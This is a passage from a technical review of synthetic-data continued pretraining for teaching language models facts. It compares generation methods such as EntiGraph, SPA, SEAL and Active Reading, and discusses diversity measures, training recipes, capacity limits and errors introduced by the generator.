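On QuALITY, the researchers took EntiGraph's score from Yang and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 Turbo as the generator. SPA's lead of 0.8 points therefore reflects a difference in generators as well as prompts. GPT-4 Turbo seems to be the better generator for this task, which makes SPA's result more impressive. Tang and colleagues also trained new models on the published EntiGraph text:

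| Training text | Tang and colleagues' training code | Yang and colleagues' training code |
|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 55.64% | 54.50% |
| SPA | 57.03% | 56.64% |

SPA's lead grows to between 1.4 and 2.1 points. However, the EntiGraph text scored 1.7 points lower in this reproduction than Yang and colleagues had reported. If repeating an experiment can change the score that much, a lead of one or two points from single runs is only suggestive. SPA is probably at least as good as EntiGraph on this test. Its leads of about five points over synthetic QA and Active Reading are more secure, because the same model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote all three corpora.

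The MultiHop-RAG results are the hardest to interpret. The untrained models already answered 61% and 73% of the questions correctly, so the articles can account for only part of the final scores. The scoring also counts only the first sentence of an answer, because the right word may turn up by chance in a longer one. In a printed sample, a model trained on EntiGraph text begins by describing what "the article discusses" and reaches the correct answer, "bettors", in its third sentence. The rule is reasonable, but it favors training text that teaches a model to answer directly, which may partly explain SPA's four-point lead with Llama 3 8B.

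The budget was also small. Fifteen million tokens is about 25,000 per article, compared with 1.7 million per article on QuALITY. The researchers stopped there because SPA was already ahead, but its lead may not hold at larger budgets.

### How the ranking changes with the budget

SEAL was slightly ahead of SPA on SQuAD when the synthetic corpus was small. SPA had overtaken it by the time the corpus reached about 27 texts per passage, or roughly a million tokens, and finished 17 points ahead. Zweiger and colleagues had tested SEAL with five texts per passage, so they could not have seen this reversal.

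On QuALITY, synthetic QA also scores higher than EntiGraph at the smaller token budget but lower at the larger one. Tang and colleagues got 52.99% with 27 million tokens of questions and answers from GPT-4 Turbo. For EntiGraph at that budget, the curve Yang and colleagues fitted to their own results gives about 50.7%. At 455 million tokens, EntiGraph is ahead by about four points, although the questions and answers came from a weaker generator.

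Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out of their Active Reading experiments because synthetic QA had an early lead over it, at 28 million tokens. In Tang and colleagues' results, EntiGraph text beats Active Reading text on QuALITY by 2.8 to 4.5 points, depending on the run, and the two are close on MultiHop-RAG. The QuALITY comparison again uses text from different generators, which could explain part of the gap, but EntiGraph did well enough that the Active Reading experiments should have included it.

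When gpt-oss-120b wrote the text, SPA's lead over synthetic QA barely changed with the token budget. From 27 million to 455 million tokens, synthetic QA rose from 47.47% to 52.33% and SPA from 52.26% to 57.03%, so the gap went from 4.8 points to 4.7. If synthetic QA's single prompt had stopped producing new material, the gap to SPA's seven prompts should have widened as the corpus grew. Two corpus sizes are limited evidence, though, and synthetic QA did level off in the much larger SimpleWikiQA experiment.

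### Why paraphrasing stalls on some tests

Yang and colleagues stopped paraphrasing the QuALITY articles because accuracy was rising slowly, yet paraphrases took a model to 86.86% on SQuAD. One difference is the expansion factor, the size of the synthetic corpus divided by the size of the source corpus. It was about 4,000 on SQuAD but only 29 for the QuALITY paraphrases. The EntiGraph corpus for QuALITY had a factor of 350. More paraphrasing might have raised the QuALITY score considerably.

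A low expansion factor can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues generated well over half a million words of paraphrases for the average SimpleWikiQA page and accuracy still leveled off at about 26%. The type of question can't be the whole explanation either, because SimpleWikiQA, like SQuAD, asks about stated facts. It makes sense, though, that paraphrases help less on QuALITY than on SQuAD, since many QuALITY questions require interpretation or draw on several paragraphs.

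An explanation based on the length of the source text fits all three results better. A SQuAD passage has about 150 tokens, so a paraphrase can keep everything in it. The early paraphrases of QuALITY's much longer articles were closer to summaries. For SimpleWikiQA, the generator has to turn each document into "an informational paragraph" that includes all the information, but a single paragraph about a long page will tend to favor the main points, and the test questions are about obscure ones.

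Nobody seems to have tested this directly by splitting the QuALITY articles into short pieces before paraphrasing them.

Paraphrasing uses tokens inefficiently even on SQuAD, where conditions suit it. SPA scored 87.68% there with 22 million tokens, slightly above the score for paraphrasing with 120 million.

### Measuring diversity

Researchers usually attribute such differences to diversity, meaning that a model learns more from synthetic texts that differ from one another. Tang and colleagues measured diversity using 105 texts about each of five source documents per test. They discarded texts under 100 words and cut the rest to 100 words, because length affects the measures.

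The simplest measure uses gzip, a standard program for compressing files. It saves space by storing repeated strings only once, so

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size of the texts}}{\text{size after compression}}$$

is high when the texts repeat one another. The researchers also replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compressed the result. This detects sentences with the same structure but different words.

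| Test | Training text | Compression ratio, words | Compression ratio, parts of speech | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | SEAL | 19.2 | 21.2 | 74.2% |
| SQuAD | Synthetic QA | 9.0 | 9.8 | 89.6% |
| SQuAD | Paraphrases | 5.1 | 7.0 | 86.9% |
| SQuAD | SPA | 4.4 | 6.0 | 91.3% |
| SQuAD | Active Reading | 4.2 | 5.9 | 90.3% |
| QuALITY | Synthetic QA | 6.7 | 9.3 | 52.3% |
| QuALITY | EntiGraph | 3.9 | 6.5 | 56.2% |
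| QuALITY | SPA | 3.7 | 6.0 | 57.0% |
| QuALITY | Active Reading | 3.3 | 5.6 | 51.8% |

SEAL's text is by far the most repetitive, and it gives the worst SQuAD score by a wide margin. The other rows support the diversity explanation much less. On SQuAD, synthetic QA is considerably more repetitive than paraphrasing, but models learn more from it. On QuALITY, Active Reading has the most varied text and the lowest accuracy of the four.

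To learn why Active Reading did badly there, Tang and colleagues took five articles and trained a separate model on the text from each strategy. The average strategy did worse than the average SPA prompt on all five articles, and many strategies failed to improve the model or made it worse. Each article has only about 17 questions, so one answer changes a score by about six points. The results for individual strategies therefore mean little, but the averages are more convincing. A model that generates many study strategies will produce some poor ones, and their text adds as much to measured diversity as text from good ones.

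The measurements have limitations. The sample contains 105 texts per document, whereas the largest SQuAD corpus has 3,200 per passage, and repetition should increase as a generator writes more. EntiGraph's texts begin with a retelling that emphasizes one entity and discuss the connection between entities last, so the 100-word limit probably cuts off that discussion, the distinctive part of the method.

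The researchers also report self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences each text shares with the others. All values are below 0.006, even for SEAL. Such low values are hard to reconcile with text that gzip can shrink to a nineteenth of its size, so the compression ratios are a safer guide to diversity.

Lin and colleagues also used self-BLEU, on synthetic text generated from 100 source documents, and found that paraphrases and synthetic QA were highly repetitive even in small amounts, while Active Reading was more varied. This agrees with Active Reading's lead on SimpleWikiQA, but it doesn't explain why synthetic QA beat paraphrasing by 22 points there, since both were repetitive.

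Yang and colleagues measured how much the synthetic texts overlap with the source, not with one another, so their figures don't show that paraphrases are almost as varied as EntiGraph text, even though the figures for the two are close.

### Whether the text contains the answers

A simpler explanation than diversity is that some methods leave out the tested facts. Lin and colleagues checked this for 100 SimpleWikiQA questions by having Llama 3.1 70B judge whether each piece of synthetic text about the relevant page contained the answer. They then counted the questions for which at least one piece did.

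With 75 pieces of text per page, each method's text contained answers to most of the questions, and coverage differed little between methods. Synthetic QA covered the most questions but scored at least 15 points below Active Reading, so missing answers can't account for much of that gap.

However, a fact that appears in only one of the 75 pieces counts the same as one that appears in all 75. The biography experiments showed that a model may need to see a fact in several forms before it can recall it, so how often each answer appears, and in what settings, could still matter. Coverage may matter more when the budget is small. In the AFCS experiments, which used only about 3,000 synthetic tokens per Wikipedia article, the method that covered the most facts also had the highest accuracy.

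### Why SEAL stops improving

Tang and colleagues noticed that many of SEAL's texts were alike in both content and format, which they call diversity collapse. SEAL's reward makes this likely because it grades each list of implications on its own. A list earns no extra reward for differing from others about the same passage, so the reward doesn't push a generator that finds one good format to try another. This matters little when five lists are enough, but a model would learn almost nothing from the thousandth list in the same format.

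Zweiger and colleagues saw an early sign of this when reward training brought diminishing returns after the second round. They attributed the slowdown to the generator having already converged on a style of short, separate facts.

SPA's implications prompt is almost word for word the one that SEAL starts from, and both projects used Qwen2.5-7B. Without reward training, text from that prompt gave 85.52% accuracy with 22 million tokens, while SEAL's reward-trained text gave 74.23% with more than five times as many tokens. Reward training had improved accuracy when there were few texts, so it seems to have made each text better but the texts less varied. This is better evidence that repetition does harm than the comparisons between unrelated prompts, although reward training may also have changed which facts the generator includes.

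Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, found a similar narrowing in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They let the model write its own prompts for turning SQuAD passages into training text, then rewarded the prompts that worked. The model proposed five prompts in each round, and the researchers measured how much their wording overlapped. The similarity score rose from 0.79 to about 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. A second version also showed the model a record of its best and worst earlier prompts. The record was meant to help it explore, but similarity rose even further, from 0.81 to 0.98.

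Narrowing didn't always lower accuracy. With the record, accuracy on new passages peaked at 45.1% after two rounds and then fell to 36.5%. Without it, accuracy stayed between 26% and 29%.

Cheong and colleagues also tried reward training with the fixed prompt that asks for several rewrites of the passage. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 40.7% over four rounds, whereas Zweiger and colleagues saw it rise from 49.4% to 55.6% over two. Cheong's rewrites got shorter each round, so they may simply have contained fewer facts. The two experiments also differed in the model, the number of texts kept after each round, and whether training included the original passage. Both groups agree that reward training can make a generator repetitive, but their experiments don't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from repetition.

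### Variation without new wording

Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, varied the training text without having a generator write anything. Each time the model goes through a document, their software replaces a random selection of the input tokens with a placeholder or with random tokens. The model still has to predict the original text. If $\tilde{x}$ is the altered input, the loss becomes

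$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_{t-1}).$$

For the Skerrow sentence, the model might have to predict "1962" from "Odile Marsh [placeholder] the lighthouse in". On the next pass, a different word would be missing. The method worked best when it replaced 15% to 30% of the tokens.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B on documents about invented companies and compared this method with ordinary training on larger synthetic corpora.

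| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original documents | 13.6% |
| Paraphrases, nine times the original amount of text | 22.35% |
| EntiGraph text, five times the original amount | 24.53% |
| Original documents with random placeholders | 26.84% |

The placeholders add no new wording, don't reorder the facts and don't connect anything the documents leave unconnected. Yet they helped at least as much as several times more synthetic text. In another comparison by Pulivarthi and colleagues, placeholders gave 27.6% and ten times as much paraphrased text gave 27.4%, so the two are best treated as equal.

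Some of the benefit of a small synthetic corpus may therefore come from preventing overfitting. With ordinary training on the original documents, the model's loss on separate questions reached its minimum within seven passes and then rose sharply. With placeholders or random tokens, the loss stayed stable. This may also relate to the invented biographies, where a model learned to predict a person's employer from the exact combination of facts before it. If some of those facts are missing on every pass, the model is more likely to learn to use the name.

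The result applies to synthetic corpora up to ten times the size of the source, far below the factors of 350 and 4,000 in the larger experiments, and every score in the table is low. Accuracy also kept rising when the researchers added paraphrases and used placeholders in those too. This combination gave their best results, so new wording evidently helps the model learn in a way that hiding words alone does not.

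## Training on the synthetic text: learning rate, data mix and forgetting

Most of the experiments so far varied the synthetic text and kept the training settings fixed. Those settings also affect how much the target model learns, and settings that work for a few hundred documents can fail on a much larger source corpus.

### A recipe for a small corpus

The EntiGraph experiment on QuALITY provides a concrete recipe. The researchers trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B. In simplified form, each training step changes the weights by

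$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

where $g$ points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

| Setting | Value | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | Overwriting what the model already knows |
| Warm-up | Learning rate climbs over the first 5% of steps | Large, poorly aimed changes at the start |
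| Decay | Learning rate then falls along a cosine curve | Too much influence from the last few batches |
| Passes over the synthetic corpus | 2 | Memorizing exact wording |
| Replay | General text in about one batch in ten | Forgetting |

The last column gives the usual reasons for such settings; the experiment did not measure each setting's effect separately. For replay, each batch had a 10% chance of coming from RedPajama, an open collection of general pretraining text, instead of the EntiGraph text.

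A single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips processed 6,090 tokens per second, so two passes over the 455 million synthetic tokens took about

$$\frac{2 \times 455{,}000{,}000}{6{,}090} \approx 149{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or 41 hours.

Replay, which mixes general text into the training data, may be optional at this scale. Lin and colleagues, who used a constant learning rate of 0.00001 in their expert-domain experiments, found that it wasn't strictly necessary and that leaving it out raised accuracy on SimpleWikiQA by a couple of percentage points. Replay is still a sensible precaution for a model that will also be used for other tasks, since scores on unrelated tests tended to fall in the recent-news experiments as the synthetic corpus grew.

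### Hiding words when the synthetic corpus is small

Two training passes are enough when the synthetic corpus is 350 times as large as the source. With only a few rewrites of each document, the model has to train on them many times, and it then overfits. KItCAT suits this case because it hides or replaces random input tokens on every pass.

Pulivarthi and colleagues tested it on four source corpora: two IBM technical manuals, the invented companies, and obscure Wikipedia pages. They trained for up to 64 passes, ending early if accuracy on separate validation questions stopped improving. The table gives average accuracy over the four corpora after training without synthetic text.

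| Target model | Before training | Ordinary training | Random placeholders | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 17.6% | 25.9% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6% | 17.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 13.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% |

The gains were eight to ten points in Mistral but about two points or less in the other models, though the researchers describe them as consistent across model families. On the Wikipedia pages, Llama 2 did worse with either kind of corruption than with ordinary training.

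They also tried two more elaborate versions. One replaces tokens with plausible alternatives chosen by another language model, and the other hides only keywords. On Mistral these averaged 23.0% and 19.6%, lower than the simple versions. A plausible substitute may mislead the model more than an obvious gap. For example, if the input says that Odile Marsh electrified the lighthouse in 1957 instead of 1962, nothing marks the year as wrong.

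On the invented companies, the researchers estimated the total computation for each method, including the cost of generating the text with a 120-billion-parameter model.

| Training text | Input | Computation (quadrillions of operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | Unchanged | 20 | 13.6% |
| Original documents | Placeholders | 30 | 27.6% |
| Ten paraphrases of each document | Unchanged | 198 | 27.4% |
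| Ten paraphrases of each document | Placeholders | 297 | 43.4% |
| EntiGraph text | Unchanged | 295 | 36.1% |
| EntiGraph text | Placeholders | 295 | 53.1% |

Placeholders matched the paraphrases with about 15% of the computation, and they raised EntiGraph's accuracy by 17 points with no extra computation. The EntiGraph set had more than twice as many tokens as the paraphrases, so the gap between those two methods is partly due to the amount of training text.

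These figures come from Mistral, the model that benefited most. The benefit would probably be smaller in a run like the one on QuALITY, where the model sees each synthetic text only twice and has less chance to overfit.

### More documents, lower recall

Lin and colleagues kept the SimpleWikiQA pages in the training set and added synthetic text about other Wikipedia pages, first four times and then sixteen times as many. Recall of facts from the original pages fell steeply, though even the larger set covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. If the total number of training steps stayed the same, part of the fall came from training less on each original page. Lin and colleagues compare this to the way search systems find the right passage less reliably as a collection grows.

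They then changed the recipe to look more like pretraining. They raised the learning rate thirtyfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, and added much more general text. Every run included 5,000 steps on the target pages, so that only the surrounding text and the length of the run varied. These are four of the six mixes they tried:

| Target pages | Other Wikipedia pages | General text | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
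| 80% | 10% | 10% | 6,250 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 12,500 |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 50,000 |
| 2.5% | 48.75% | 48.75% | 200,000 |

The text about Wikipedia pages was all synthetic. As the share of target text shrank, accuracy fell and then recovered on both SimpleWikiQA and Natural Questions, a set of more ordinary factual questions used to check for forgetting. In the longest run, the target pages made up only a fortieth of the text, but SimpleWikiQA accuracy recovered to the level reached by fine-tuning on those pages alone.

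The longest run recovered, but it used 839 billion tokens, 40 times as many as the fine-tuning run it matched. Someone with a few hundred manuals has little reason to train on that much text, and raising the learning rate without the extra text would risk the damage seen in the shorter runs.

### Why the extra text restored recall

Lin and colleagues suspect that at a low learning rate the model can't free enough capacity for many new facts. A higher rate lets the weights change more, but it also damages what the model could already do, and training on general text repairs that damage. This explains the Natural Questions results. It is harder to explain why the model also recalls the target facts better when it has trained on them no more than before.

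The simplest explanation is that the damaged model had stored the facts but could no longer answer questions properly. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the result, because the weak models still gave sensible answers of the right kind. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the model from the 40% run named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year according to the same page. It had connected Hinton with the award but not with the right date. The researchers also suggest that varied text makes the weights more "plastic", so that new facts are easier to absorb.

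They attribute the recovery to general text, but synthetic text about other Wikipedia pages increased by exactly the same amount and could have caused it instead. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, varied biographies of "celebrities" made other people's facts easier to recall, while ordinary Wikipedia pages and books did not. The other text may also have limited overfitting by spreading out the repetitions of each target page, which is how Lee and colleagues explain a similar benefit of general text.

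Three experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Change one kind of text at a time.** Fill the rest of the longest run with only general text, or with only synthetic text about other pages.
- **Train on the target pages first, then on general text alone.** If recall rises without further exposure to the pages, the facts were already in the weights and the general text made them accessible again. Greater plasticity could help only if the general text came before the target pages or alongside them.
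- **Put the right page in the weak model's prompt.** If the model still picks the wrong winner, its ability to read and answer has suffered, not just its memory.

### WikiExpert: the method applied to all of Wikipedia

Lin and colleagues used the new recipe to train Meta WikiExpert-8B. They generated a trillion tokens of Active Reading text from Wikipedia's six million articles and mixed it with an equal amount of general text. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mix for four passes, or 8 trillion tokens in all. The table compares its closed-book accuracy with that of other models on SimpleQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a set of questions from trivia websites.

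| Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| WikiExpert-8B | 23.5% | 68.5% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.1% | 71.9% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2 236B | 10.2% | 80.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1% | 82.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 24.9% | 82.9% | 40.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model beat a model fifty times its size on SimpleQA's obscure questions. On the other two tests, it gained only two to four points and still scored below every larger model. Those tests ask about better-known facts, which ordinary pretraining already covers in many forms, so extra text about them adds less. AFCS showed the same pattern, with no gain on the most visited Wikipedia pages.

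WikiExpert also got worse at some other tasks, although half of its training text was general. Its score fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on school mathematics problems and from 48.0% to 39.4% on short programming tasks. Most of its other test scores changed by about a point or less.

All the larger models in the table date from 2024, and the best models now recall far more facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages without reasoning. This test differs from SimpleQA and may be easier, but a model that answers less than a quarter of SimpleQA correctly is unlikely to score close to 60% on it.

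Newer models of WikiExpert's size may not have caught up with it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation between 93 models. Among models of the same size, newer ones did not score measurably higher. Li argues that facts can't be compressed the way reasoning skills can. But WikiExpert tripled its SimpleQA score without adding parameters, which suggests that small models can hold more rare facts than ordinary training gives them.

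WikiExpert still learned much less about each page than the expert-domain model, which scored 66% on SimpleWikiQA, a subset with about four fifths of SimpleQA's questions. Even if all of WikiExpert's correct SimpleQA answers were in that subset, it would have scored only about 29% there. Part of the reason is that it trained on fewer synthetic tokens per article, about 670,000 compared with about 1.6 million in the expert-domain experiment. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap, so competition between articles probably matters too.

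### How common a fact has to be

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models of different sizes on a mix of invented biographies and web text. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the facts in 1.28 million biographies when the biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

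Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing from them after training on each one about 3,000 times.

The researchers explain this by treating a model as a container with room for $M$ bits of information. Let $r$ be the share of biographies in the mix and $p$ the frequency of a particular fact within them. Spending one bit on that fact lowers the average loss by $rp$. The model could instead spend the bit on web text, where the loss falls with capacity as $C + AM^{-\alpha}$. The fact is worth storing only if

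$$r\,p > (1-r)\,A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}.$$

A model that minimizes its loss allocates no capacity to a fact just below this threshold, however long training lasts. When $r$ is small, the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact is proportional to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of about 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts 14 times as rare. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise models recall as a function of both model size and how often a topic appears.

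Two remedies improved learning in tests without increasing the biographies' share of the mix. The first is to remove some biographies, so that the model sees each remaining one more often. Removing half of the 1.28 million biographies raised accuracy on the full set from near zero to 37.5%, but removing only 37.5% of them left accuracy near zero. The second is to add very compact versions of the biographies. The researchers tested this by continuing to train a small model on real Wikipedia biographies, adding lines with only a name, birth date and occupation. The model learned about four times as many facts when these lines amounted to 10% of the original biographies' tokens, and about twenty times as many at 30%.

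This favors short forms such as questions and fact lists when the synthetic corpus is a small part of the mix, since an essay uses more tokens per fact. The thresholds are less of a concern when the source corpus is small. Even in Lin and colleagues' longest run, each target page's share of the text was about 18 times that of each biography in the failed 30% run, and the model was 20 times as large. In WikiExpert's training, each article had only a fiftieth of that share, so thresholds could have kept the model from learning some minor facts.

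Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect in a 2024 follow-up to their biography experiments. When the training data had seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, models stored a twentieth as much from facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the useless text. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, the reduction was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text cut the twentyfold reduction to twofold, because the model learned which texts were worth storing. A developer could easily mark synthetic texts in this way, though the experiment tested only small models trained from scratch. In continued pretraining, the model has already learned much of what it can from general text, so general text should take up less of the capacity needed for new facts. This may be why general text did no such harm in Lin and colleagues' study.

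### How much a model can store

The same follow-up measured capacity in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The attributes of one invented person carry about 48 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about two bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found 3.6 bits per parameter, but they measured memorization of random data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead estimates the smallest network that can memorize a dataset perfectly.

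At two bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could store 16 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion. Even at a generous ten bits per token, the QuALITY texts would take up 13 million bits, less than a thousandth of the model's capacity. Pretraining has already filled some of that capacity, but a model that fails to learn a few hundred documents is unlikely to have run out of space.

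Paraphrasing doesn't seem to use up extra capacity. A model trained on 40 different versions of each biography stored about as much knowledge per parameter as one trained for the same time on constantly changing templates. Capacity was slightly lower with only one fixed version of each biography, which the researchers attribute to the model using some of its capacity to store sentence structures.

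Synthetic text that states facts in both directions and spells out many of their consequences may use more of a model's capacity than text that only paraphrases them. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a table of real companies. Learning the same facts in both directions took as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts, and so did learning facts that followed from others, such as the difference between two companies' founding dates. The extra capacity hardly matters for a few hundred documents, but it could for all of Wikipedia.

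Lu and colleagues also found that a model's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its size and levels off after about 1,000 passes over the training data. They estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes to memorize the 15 billion facts in Wikidata. When their models learned one kind of fact and then another, the later facts overwrote many of the earlier ones. A developer with several sets of documents should therefore shuffle them together, or replay the earlier sets when adding new ones.

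## What the generator contributes: errors and borrowed knowledge

Continued pretraining treats every sentence of the synthetic corpus alike, whether it comes from the source documents, the generator's own training or the generator's misreading of those documents. The target model's gains in the results so far may therefore come more from the knowledge of a stronger generator than from the documents, and the target model may have learned falsehoods along with the facts.

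### Replacing the strong generator

Distillation means training a small model on a stronger model's output. It could partly explain EntiGraph's main result, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text that Llama 3 8B trained on. GPT-4's memory of the articles can't account for the whole gain, since GPT-4 scored only 51.30% without access to them and the small model reached 56.22%. But GPT-4 could still have added some knowledge, for instance by explaining background that a story leaves out.

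Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the same two prompts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is from the same family as the target model, Llama 3 8B, and the same size. They generated 334 million tokens and trained the target on them with the same settings as before. Accuracy again rose log-linearly, with the same slope but a lower starting point. At 334 million tokens it had passed GPT-4's closed-book score and was still rising. Training on the weaker generator's paraphrases again produced lower accuracy than training on its EntiGraph text.

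These results allow a rough estimate of how much the stronger generator adds. The curve fitted to the GPT-4 Turbo results gives about 55% at 334 million tokens, a gain of 15.5 points. The weaker generator's text brought at least 11.8 points, so at least three quarters of the gain remains without a stronger model. If both scores keep rising by five points per tenfold increase in tokens, a generator that starts $d$ points lower needs $10^{d/5}$ times as many tokens to reach the same score. Here $d$ is at most about 3.7, so the weaker generator would need at most about five and a half times as many.

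The remaining quarter isn't necessarily borrowed knowledge either, because a stronger model also tends to comprehend the source text better. With the article in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 86.09% of the QuALITY questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 72.60%. A generator that misinterprets a story will write worse training text about it, regardless of its other knowledge. Yang says in the thesis that the EntiGraph experiments allowed distillation from GPT-4 because they aimed to use a small corpus efficiently, not to show that a model can improve by training on its own output.

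Tang and colleagues compared generators on QuALITY at a fixed budget of 27 million tokens.

| Generator | Synthetic QA | SPA's seven prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.99% | – |
| GPT-4o | 51.31% | 55.49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.47% | 52.26% |

Switching from GPT-4o to gpt-oss-120b lowers the score by three to four points with either method, and switching from SPA to synthetic QA lowers it by four to five points with either generator. The choice of generator therefore matters about as much as the choice of prompts, at least on this test. But gpt-oss-120b costs only about a fiftieth as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo. SPA scored 57.03% with 455 million tokens from gpt-oss-120b, which cost about a third as much as 27 million from GPT-4 Turbo. Someone with a limited budget may do better with a cheap generator and more text.

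Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.27% on SQuAD after training on text it wrote itself. Any outside knowledge in that text was already in the model's weights, so none of the gain can come from a better-informed generator.

Active Reading gives similar evidence on obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B scored four points higher when trained on text from a generator of its own size than on text from a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger generator almost certainly stores more facts from Wikipedia, so its text should have produced the higher score if the gains came mainly from borrowed knowledge.

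Lin and colleagues list an implausible score of 75.76% for the 70-billion-parameter model before training, in both the 2025 preprint and the published version. It may be an open-book result entered by mistake. With the right page in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 65.85% and the 70-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 90.55%, so 75.76% would be plausible for the larger base model if it also had the page. The comparison between generators doesn't depend on this score.

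### How many unsupported statements get in

Yang and colleagues checked EntiGraph's text for invented claims by labeling 150 randomly chosen sentences by hand. They judged 53% to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character or theme. The source article supported 94.4% of the rest (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%).

That rate has a wide interval because it is based on about four unsupported sentences out of some 70. The researchers also labeled their own method's output, and they didn't check whether the subjective sentences were reasonable. This gap matters for QuALITY because many of its questions require interpretation. If a sentence is wrong about what a character fears, it could lead the target model to a wrong answer and still not count as an error in the audit.

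Even a small error rate produces many errors in a corpus of this size. At 25 tokens per sentence, 455 million tokens make about 18 million sentences, of which about 8.5 million are not subjective. If 5% of those are unsupported, the corpus contains roughly 430,000 unsupported statements, or 1,600 per article. An article has only about 200 sentences, so the target model trains on about eight unsupported statements for every sentence in the article. The confidence interval gives a range of about 120,000 to 950,000 unsupported statements across the corpus.

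### Why repeated errors do more harm

The target model improved anyway, probably because most of these errors were outnumbered. Suppose the corpus states one fact many times, a share $e$ of the statements are wrong, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over $m$ different answers. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the right answer a probability of $1-e$ and each wrong answer $e/m$. The right answer stays the likeliest as long as

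$$1 - e > \frac{e}{m}.$$

The correct answer remains the most common one until half of the statements are wrong if all the wrong statements agree, or until about 91% are wrong if they are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers.

The effect of a 5% average error rate therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. If the generator gets every fact wrong one time in 20, a model that picks the most likely answer could still get all of them right. But if it gets the same 5% of facts wrong every time, the model will learn those facts wrongly, and more synthetic text will make it more confident in those errors. A random sample of sentences would have an error rate of about 5% in both cases, so auditors would have to collect many texts about the same fact and check whether their errors agree.

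A generator is likely to repeat an error across texts when the error comes from its general knowledge, because it draws on the same knowledge on every call. In the Skerrow pamphlet example, it may call Odile Marsh an engineer because people who electrify lighthouses usually are. It would probably make this error in most of its texts, whereas it might miswrite 1962 as 1926 only once. If a company has changed a well-known product, the generator might keep giving the old specification. A wrong entry in a list of extracted facts also tends to produce the same error across the texts generated from that list.

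Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied the difference between scattered and consistent errors with small models trained from scratch. The training text had 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Let $p$ be the probability the model gave to the correct solution, and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ the probabilities it gave to all the wrong solutions the error-making software could have produced. Krestnikov calculated the correct solution's share of the total,

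$$s = \frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}.$$

A model that only reproduces frequencies would score 50%. The largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% against random errors but 48.8% against the consistent rules. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random. In a separate experiment, one false rule was an exception. Correct solutions got 55.6% against it, and Krestnikov has no established explanation for this result.

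Another of Krestnikov's experiments illustrates the benefit of scattering errors. A very small model favored the correct solution over a wrong one in 47% of comparisons when each type of problem had one false rule, and in 90% when each had ten, although the correct solutions' share of the total probability fell. Krestnikov treats the 90% as a flaw in the measure, since the model had not become more likely to produce correct solutions. But users usually see only a model's top answer, so they benefit when the wrong answers split the remaining probability.

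These models are tiny and half of their training solutions were wrong, so the percentages don't apply to a synthetic corpus. But the experiments suggest that next-token training does little to keep a model from learning an error the generator makes consistently.

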